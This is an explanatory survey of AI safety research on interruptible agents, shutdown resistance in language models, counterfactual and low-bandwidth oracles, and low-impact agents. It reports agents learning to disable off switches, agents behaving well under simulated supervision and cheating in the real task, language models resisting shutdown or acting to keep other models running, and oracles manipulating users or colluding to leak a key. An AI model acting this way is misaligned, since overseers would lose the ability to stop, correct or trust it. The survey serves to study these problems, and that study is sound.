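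A button that the agent must sometimes ignore is a poor failsafe, especially because it is least reliable early on, when the agent has learned the least. The problem only affects agents that are still learning, since θ can be 1 once training is over and the policy is fixed. El Mhamdi and colleagues add that the slow schedules guard against an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, so θ could rise faster in practice. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether θ can rise faster without losing the guarantee.

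Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, object that designers have to find the right schedule by experiment. In their alternative, the button always works. Pressing it gives the operator control of the robot's body and connects the agent to a simulation, where it keeps working and earning reward. The simulation has to match reality closely, because an agent that found its task easier there might learn to get itself interrupted. This method also relies on deceiving the agent, which Armstrong had wanted to avoid.

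The theorems concern what an agent learns from interruptions, but an agent that can reason about its button may not need to experience interruptions to learn about them. Yudkowsky (2017) argues in *Interruptibility* that the method doesn't help if an AI foresees an interruption before anyone has ever switched it off. Simple learners foresee very little. Riedl and Harrison trained an agent without interruptions in a small grid world, then began pressing the button after training. The agent's score fell from 9,967 to 5,655, but it didn't try to disable the button.

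Orseau and Armstrong's idealised agent plans ahead, so the guarantee extends beyond agents that merely repeat what worked before. But the agent's models cover only how the world responds to its actions, and none of them includes a device that changes those actions. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that understands its own hardware as part of the world and so could work out what the button does. Yudkowsky adds that such an agent would have no reason to preserve the code that makes it interruptible.

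Orseau and Armstrong themselves raise the case of an agent that people switch off for an hour every night at 2 a.m. The agent should prepare by leaving its work in a safe state, but it has no reason to do so if it acts as if interruptions will never happen. They suggest that this may need "a completely different solution".

### Several agents

Agents that learn side by side can also learn from each other's interruptions. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is very close behind, for fear of a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, and Adam can no longer brake safely when there is snow on the road.

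The 2016 definition refers to the best policy, but when there are several learners, each agent's best policy depends on what the others do. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead require that the agents keep exploring and that interruptions don't affect what an agent learns from a given action in a given state. Q-learning meets this requirement if every agent can see what all the others do, but not if each sees only its own actions. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and both get a reward of 1 if their choices match, and interruptions force the second agent to choose 1. If the first agent can't see the second's choices, it learns a lower value for 0 the more often the interruptions happen.

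Their remedy is to signal all agents when any of them is interrupted and have them discard what they observed in that step. This avoids the bias from deleting whole episodes, because in their model the chance of an interruption depends on the state and the chosen actions, not on what those actions lead to.

### The off-switch test

In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues built a test for safe interruptibility. An agent crosses a small grid to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. On the way, it has to pass a square that half the time holds it until the episode ends, for a total of about −100. The agent can take a longer route to step on a button that disables the interruption, but a safely interruptible agent should ignore the button.

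Rainbow, an off-policy method based on Q-learning, did not learn to disable the interruption, as the theory predicts. Leike and colleagues first had to make sure that Rainbow learned from the action it was forced to take rather than the one it had proposed. A2C, an on-policy method that adjusts the policy directly to earn more reward, learned to disable the interruption.

In another grid, the agent could drink whisky for a reward of 5, after which 90 percent of its moves were random. Rainbow drank the whisky because it valued the route to the goal as though its later moves would not be random. A version of Rainbow with Sarsa's update avoided the whisky. The drawback of ignoring interruptions is therefore that the agent also ignores damage to its own ability to act.

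Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that these results depend on the quantity a method maximises, not on whether the method is on-policy or off-policy. An on-policy variant of Sarsa that works like Safe Sarsa did not learn to disable the off switch, but evolution strategies did. Evolution strategies try out whole policies and favour those that earn the most reward, so any reward lost to an interruption counts against a policy.

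In a further test, a supervisor simulated the agent's behaviour and stopped it in the real task if it had cheated in the simulation. Agents trained with evolution strategies learned to behave well in the simulation and cheat in the real task. Q-learning agents cheated in both, so the supervisor caught them every time and they earned less reward.

### Language models

Orseau and Armstrong didn't know whether policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly instead of learning a table of values, could easily be made safely interruptible. These methods include A2C and the reinforcement learning methods that developers commonly use to train language models.

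The best-known evidence on such models comes from the maths-problem tests by Jeremy Schlatter's team at Palisade Research, in which Grok 4 was the hardest model to correct. According to Thorstad, it resisted in 67 percent of runs even when told to accept shutdown if this interrupted its task. The rate fell to 2 percent when the instruction was given priority over "literally any other instruction". Thorstad notes that nothing harmful depended on the outcome and that most of the thirteen models showed little sign of resisting shutdown.

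In reply, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* attributes the resistance to conflicting instructions. In a similar setup, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted shutdown immediately in 7 percent of runs, and in 84 percent when it was told in advance to allow shutdown. The rate reached 100 percent, over 1,000 runs, when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. It remained at 100 percent when the researchers told the model that it would be wiped and replaced. The model also always complied if the shutdown request came after it had finished its task.

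A participant in a December 2025 project sprint run by BlueDot, an AI safety training organisation, repeated the comparison on OpenAI's o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs under Palisade's instructions, and in none under Google DeepMind's.

A commenter on the Google DeepMind post replied that clear instructions can outweigh a model's reasons for avoiding shutdown without removing those reasons. One of the researchers answered that wanting to finish an assigned task differs from a general drive to survive. That is a fair reading of the experiment, but Omohundro's chess machine resists being switched off even though it has no general drive to survive.

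Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research in which models acted to keep other models running. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating human concern for others, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. The goal of finishing their own task doesn't obviously explain this behaviour.

None of these results contradicts the 2016 theorems, which don't cover the methods used to train these models. The models also read about the shutdown in advance and could reason about it, as in Yudkowsky's objection. The models' compliance doesn't show that they are safely interruptible in Orseau and Armstrong's sense. To test that, researchers would have to interrupt a model repeatedly during training and compare what it learned with what an uninterrupted copy learned.

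## Counterfactual oracles and low-impact agents

Designers can build an oracle, an AI system confined to answering questions, instead of making an acting agent interruptible. An oracle can still cause harm because people act on its answers, and one rewarded for accuracy may exploit this.

Such an oracle may choose forecasts that make themselves true. If it predicts that a company's shares will soon be worthless, investors and customers may desert the company, causing it to fail. Several forecasts can be self-confirming, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that even a system that only predicts can then in effect choose among them. The forum post *Predicting perverse donors* adds that a forecast could push people into strategies they would never have thought of, if the outcomes of those strategies are more self-confirming than ordinary ones and the system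 can find them.

The oracle may also use its answers to gain more freedom. In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong (2017) imagines an oracle that knows an argument that would persuade its user, Alice, to release it. Once released, it gets the maximum reward. To make the problem precise, he replaces the argument with a secret key and adds an eavesdropper, Eve, who sees whatever Alice sees and represents the part of Alice's mind that is open to manipulation. The oracle gets the maximum reward if Eve learns the key. Alice needs a useful answer that doesn't contain the key, but she doesn't know how long the key is.

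### Answers that nobody reads

As a remedy, Armstrong's 2015 forum post *an oracle standard trick* recommended sending every oracle's output through a random process that has a tiny chance of blocking it, and making the oracle's utility depend only on the worlds where the output is blocked. The oracle then acts as if nobody will read its message, the same effective disbelief that he used in his shutdown designs.

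One commenter asked why an AI that believed nobody was listening would bother to answer. Armstrong replied that, as in the shutdown designs, only the utility function changes, and it still gives the oracle a reason to answer. A stronger objection is that the more people rely on an oracle, the more its forecasts describe a world that has just lost its best source of guidance. Asked about the stock market, it would predict how traders behave when their usual forecasts fail to arrive. Losing one answer is less disruptive than losing the oracle, but the forecast will still be off by however much that answer would have changed what people do.

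*Three Oracle designs* (Armstrong, 2016) presented a first draft of the paper with three oracles, one of which was not robust to slight flaws in its construction. The November 2017 version kept two, the counterfactual oracle and an "on-policy" oracle that chooses from a short list of answers. A 2018 revision with Xavier O'Rorke renamed the on-policy oracle the low-bandwidth oracle.

### How the counterfactual oracle works

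1. Alice specifies a quantity F that a machine will later be able to measure, such as a company's profit.
2. The oracle produces a number o, its answer, and the system stores it.
3. A rare random event E, the erasure event, either happens or doesn't. Neither Alice nor the oracle can influence it.
4. If E doesn't happen, the oracle immediately gets a reward of 0 and its episode ends. Only then does Alice read the answer.
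5. If E happens, nobody sees the answer. A machine waits until it can measure F and then scores the oracle.

The oracle's reward is therefore

R = I_E · S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, a forecaster gets the highest average score by reporting the true expected value. Suppose F is 1 if it rains tomorrow and 0 if it doesn't, the chance of rain is 70 percent, and the score is −(F − o)². An answer of 0.7 scores −0.21 on average, while 0.5 scores −0.25 and 1 scores −0.3.

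There are many such rules. Any strictly convex smooth function g, meaning one whose graph curves upwards everywhere, gives the rule

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) g′(o)

The average score is the height of the tangent line to g at o, measured at the true expected value of F. This line lies below the graph of g except at o, so the forecaster does best by choosing o equal to the expected value.

The oracle gets no reward without an erasure, so it can only improve its average score when one happens. Nobody reads the answer in that case, so F doesn't depend on it. The best answer is therefore E(F | erasure), the expected value of F if nobody reads the forecast. The oracle gains nothing by revealing the key, because Eve sees it only after the episode has ended with a reward of 0.

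The counterfactual design puts no limit on the length of an answer, unlike the low-bandwidth design. Alice can ask many questions at once and add up the scores. She can also ask for the most likely value of a quantity and its probability. Truthfully reporting a probability p scores g(p) on average, so if g is increasing, the oracle does best by naming the most likely value.

### Twenty-six companies

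Armstrong tested the design on 26 fictional companies, one for each letter of the alphabet. A neural network with a single hidden layer of 128 units forecast the profit of a company picked at random. In the 2017 version, profits vary randomly around an average that falls from one letter to the next. The revision fixes profits at 26 for the first company, 25 for the second, and so on.

If the oracle publishes a forecast, the company earns 70 percent of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60 percent of the forecast. For example, if it would have made 6 and the forecast is 6, it makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

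The network learned only from erased forecasts. Its error fell to zero on these forecasts but not on published ones. Early in training, the published forecasts were more accurate than the erased ones, because publishing even a random guess moves profits towards it.

Contrary to the 2017 text, a published forecast can be right even when the profit isn't 0. The text's claim does hold for a forecast that equals the unpublished profit. The self-confirming forecast, which the paper doesn't calculate, is the solution of f = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6f. This is f = 10.5, and publishing it would produce a profit of 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. An oracle rewarded for public accuracy would move towards that forecast, while the counterfactual oracle stays at 6 and is wrong by 1.8 every time somebody reads its forecast.

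The network was far too simple to manipulate anyone, so the experiment shows the difference between the two targets but doesn't test whether the design would restrain a capable system.

### What the design requires of its users

A machine has to score the answer without human help, so Alice must fully define F in advance. She could supply some of the data herself after an erasure, but Armstrong warns that this would take great discipline. The scoring machine must also resist tampering by the oracle.

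Erasures are rare, but what Alice does after one determines what the oracle predicts the rest of the time. If she asks the same question again, the first oracle has to forecast a world in which she reads the second answer, and its forecast can again become self-confirming. She therefore has to wait until the machine has scored the erased answer before asking again.

In the discussion of *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's announcement of the work, a reader suggested that the oracle could assume all its later answers would be erased too. Armstrong replied that the oracle would then be describing a world in which Alice asks n times, gets no answer each time, and becomes very frustrated. If one erasure has probability ε, that world has probability εⁿ. He preferred to make erasures rarer.

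Another reader asked what would stop an oracle from answering every question with the key until Alice read it. The oracle has no reason to do this if it cares only about the current episode. The reader thought that relying on this condition amounted to assuming the AI would "play nice". Armstrong replied that designers choose the oracle's reward and can make that reward end with the episode. His reply answers the objection for an agent whose utility function people write down, but less clearly for one whose goals emerge from training.

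### A short list of answers

The low-bandwidth oracle must choose its answer from a list too short to encode the key. A key of six binary digits has 64 possible values, so an oracle with ten permitted answers can't reveal it. But Alice has to guess how short a dangerous message could be.

People read this oracle's answer before its reward arrives, so it can still make its forecasts come true. It is safest to ask about facts that are already settled but not yet known, and worst to ask questions where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely, such as which shares will rise. Armstrong's own first example, choosing the best share of the year, is one of these risky questions. The advantage of this design is that it does not need a machine to do the scoring. For example, Alice could list a thousand research projects, fund the oracle's choice and another picked at random, and reward the oracle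 if she judges its choice the better of the two.

Splitting a big question among several oracles is dangerous. Suppose a prize lies behind one of a hundred doors and traps lie behind the rest. Alice asks one oracle for the first digit of the right door and another for the second. Ten possible answers are enough for each oracle to pass on three bits of a six-bit key, so together they can reveal all of it. They don't need to communicate, since each can work out what the other would find useful. Alice can prevent this only if she can check and reward the first answer before she asks for the second, for instance if a sign behind the first correct door confirms that she is on the right track.

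### The 2019 debate

In 2019, Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for good questions to put to either oracle. He reported in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* that the best ideas for the counterfactual oracle were to ask it what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult piece of work themselves. Wei Dai won $350 for suggestions of this kind. People have to be ready to do the work whenever the oracle's answer is erased, but the rest of the time they get the result at once.

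One entrant proposed that people do that work with the oracle's help on smaller questions. Dai worried that the oracle might then answer the smaller questions in ways that made the main one easier to predict. Erasing the smaller answers as well would prevent this, but people would have to do all the work by hand, and the number of questions grows exponentially with the number of layers.

Christiano asked whether the oracle needed a utility function, and Armstrong (2019) showed in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that it doesn't. A system that predicts the next item in a series can receive a special symbol whenever an erasure happens. Its users then always ask what would come next if that symbol had just appeared. They can also ask for the forecast without the symbol, and the difference indicates how much the published forecast could manipulate them.

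The same post extends the idea to agents that act. Let b stand for the routes of influence that designers want to rule out, such as a person reading the forecast or pressing a shutdown button. In a causal diagram, these are variables that lie between the agent's action a and the outcome o. The agent picks the action that maximises

Σ P(b | â) · E(S(o, a) | b, a)

where the sum runs over the possible values of b and â is a default action. The agent thus scores each action as if b had the probabilities it would have under the default. For an oracle this works well, because a random event controls who reads the answer. For a shutdown button, the formula appears to leave the agent an incentive to manage the news, as in the asteroid example.

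*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* translates the design into ordinary machine learning, where an erasure means that the system has selected an episode for training. The system selects episodes at random after the oracle has answered, so the oracle can't behave well in training and differently in use. The post still says it is wrong or misleading to call the oracles "both safe and useful". For example, an oracle might foresee that a hostile government or AI will seize control of its training data, and give answers that suit the future controller.

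Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected that the scoring machine is a physical object, so a capable oracle might hack it. A participant answered that a machine that only measures the distance between two numbers is much harder to manipulate than a person. This raised the question of what goal training would instil. An oracle that minimises its true error and one that minimises the error the machine reports behave identically until one tampers with the machine, so training can't distinguish between them. Even an oracle that minimises its true error might try to change the outcome to fit its answer. Designers need an oracle that ignores its own influence on the outcome, which the participant called "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

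It was also unclear whether a trained oracle would optimise only for the current episode. One commenter noted that if a training method keeps models that succeed and scrambles those that fail, the surviving models will tend to behave in ways that also help them in later episodes. Christiano replied that most common methods are known to optimise roughly for reward within an episode. Participants thought evolutionary methods might still have the problem. These methods were also the ones that produced agents that disabled the off switch in Langlois and Everitt's tests.

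Others worried that an oracle might produce a persuasive escape message by accident early in learning. The reply was that the chance of this is tiny, since nothing pushes the oracle towards such messages. A related worry was that the zero rewards for answers that people read would confuse a learner. Designers can avoid this by skipping the learning step in those episodes.

Erasure also gives less protection when there are many oracles. Suppose several trading firms each run one, with separate random erasures. When one firm's answer is erased, the other firms' forecasts still move the market, so its oracle learns from a market shaped by forecasts much like its own. It may then learn to make self-confirming forecasts. The firms could share a single erasure event, but they would have to coordinate, and each oracle would have to be sure that no others existed outside the arrangement. A commenter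 on *Oracle paper* described a subtler failure, in which an oracle treats its own choice as evidence of what similar oracles have already done. Giving a dangerous answer would raise its estimate of the probability that an earlier oracle had done the same, escaped and was about to free it.

### Later work on predictors

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) avoids the problem by asking for a separate forecast for each way people might react. Suppose people take measures against an epidemic if and only if a forecast puts the chance of an outbreak above one half, and the measures always work. No single forecast can be right, because a high one prevents the outbreak and a low one allows it. But if the oracle forecasts that an outbreak is certain without measures and impossible with them, it is right whatever people do. The method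 requires that the forecast affect the outcome only through people's reaction. An oracle might also misstate the consequences of an option to steer people away from it, since nobody can score a forecast about an action that nobody takes.

The largest current project of this kind is Scientist AI, a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a powerful predictor with no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* cites Armstrong's paper and suggests asking the predictor to answer as if its output had no influence. The more recent design uses what *AI Safety* (2026) calls consequence-invariant training, in which the predictor can forecast how an action would change the world but does not score better on its training objective by causing that change. For example, a separate program might propose installing a software patch, and a further layer would permit this only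 if the predicted risks were below set limits.

According to *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), the predictor treats its published forecasts as outside interventions on the world. If several self-confirming forecasts are possible, a program around the predictor chooses among them using explicit criteria that people can audit. The paper does not settle whether the predictor could be dangerous during training, while it still makes errors. The forum participants had a similar worry about oracles that had barely begun to learn.

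*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) objects to removing an oracle's influence, because people consult oracles so they can act on the answers. It instead removes the oracle's choice between self-confirming forecasts by having the oracle answer with a set of values. The answer loses some precision, but unlike the answer from Armstrong's oracle, it describes the world in which people hear it.

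### Low-impact agents

An oracle's safety depends on its having no way to affect the world except through its answers. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2015, released more widely in 2017), Armstrong and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein looked for a restriction that would also work for agents that act. They proposed that an AI should pursue its task while leaving the world much as it would have been if nobody had switched the AI on. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips would then make a few more of them and do little else.

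The AI's utility function is

U = u − μR

where u rewards the task, R measures the AI's impact and μ sets how much impact matters. The task reward has an upper limit and the penalty has none, so that no amount of success can pay for unlimited disruption. Suppose u can't exceed 1 and μ is 100. A modest plan that earns 0.9 with an impact of 0.001 is worth 0.8, while a takeover that earns the full 1 with an impact of 0.5 is worth −49.

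The comparison again depends on a noisy wire, which here carries the signal that switches the AI on. The AI estimates what the world would be like if the signal got through and if it didn't. A sealed box hides the AI so that people don't change their behaviour just because they can see it running.

Comparing the two worlds atom by atom would be useless, since every action eventually moves every particle. Chance events also magnify trivial causes. If an AI serves apricots instead of biscuits to a capricious voter and this tips a close election, the result is important but the AI's impact should still count as low, because nobody could have predicted it. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore compare probabilities, and suggest several measures:

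- Choose billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of their values. An AI could hardly gain great power without disturbing some of them.
- Take a wide range of utility functions, and check how much the news that the AI is on changes the expected value of any of them.
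- Ask how much data about the world, perhaps fifty years later, an ideal reasoner would need to tell whether the AI had been on.

The formula for the last of these seems to have the wrong sign. It sets R equal to the share of the data that the reasoner needs. That share is larger when the AI leaves fewer traces, so subtracting μR would penalise the AI for having little impact.

An AI with no impact would be useless. Designers could start with a very high weight μ on the impact penalty R and lower it until the AI does something, but the AI might already be dangerous at that setting. Armstrong and Levinstein prefer to exempt particular effects from the penalty. If the AI's only task is to send a message, the penalty R can exclude whatever follows from the message. This blocks every other route of influence, but the message remains as dangerous as any oracle's answer.

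A safer exemption depends on the result. Suppose a random device would choose one of a thousand shares if the AI did not, and its owners will announce afterwards whether the chosen share beat all the others. R compares only worlds in which they announce success. The AI can then raise the chance of success far above one in a thousand, but the world that follows must look like one in which the random device happened to choose the best share.

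Two AIs can also do together what neither would do alone. Suppose people need to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. One AI supplies the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical, and each is designed to consider only worlds where the other is off. The laser misses in those worlds, so supplying the right coordinate has little impact. In reality both are on, and the laser destroys the asteroid.

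The forum version of this example, *high impact from low impact*, concedes that one of the AIs could build a subagent that behaves well if the other AI is off and "completely crazily" if it is on. Commenting on Armstrong's *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017), the researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that if the AI must work out the physics itself, even a "correct" coordinate might influence the world in some unintended way. The scheme also fails if the AIs are robots that can see each other, because each then has to explain away what it observes.

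Armstrong and Levinstein admit that the AI might lower the penalty R by altering the part of itself that estimates probabilities, because it calculates R from those estimates. An AI that truly aimed at low impact would have no reason to do this, but they don't find that argument fully reassuring. Several low-impact AIs might also have a large impact together. Making each AI indifferent to the others would deal with this, though Armstrong and Levinstein caution that such patching stops "when we can no longer think of reasons it is unsafe".

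Later measures of side effects include relative reachability, which penalises an agent for making situations harder to reach, and attainable utility preservation, which penalises it for changing its ability to achieve other goals.
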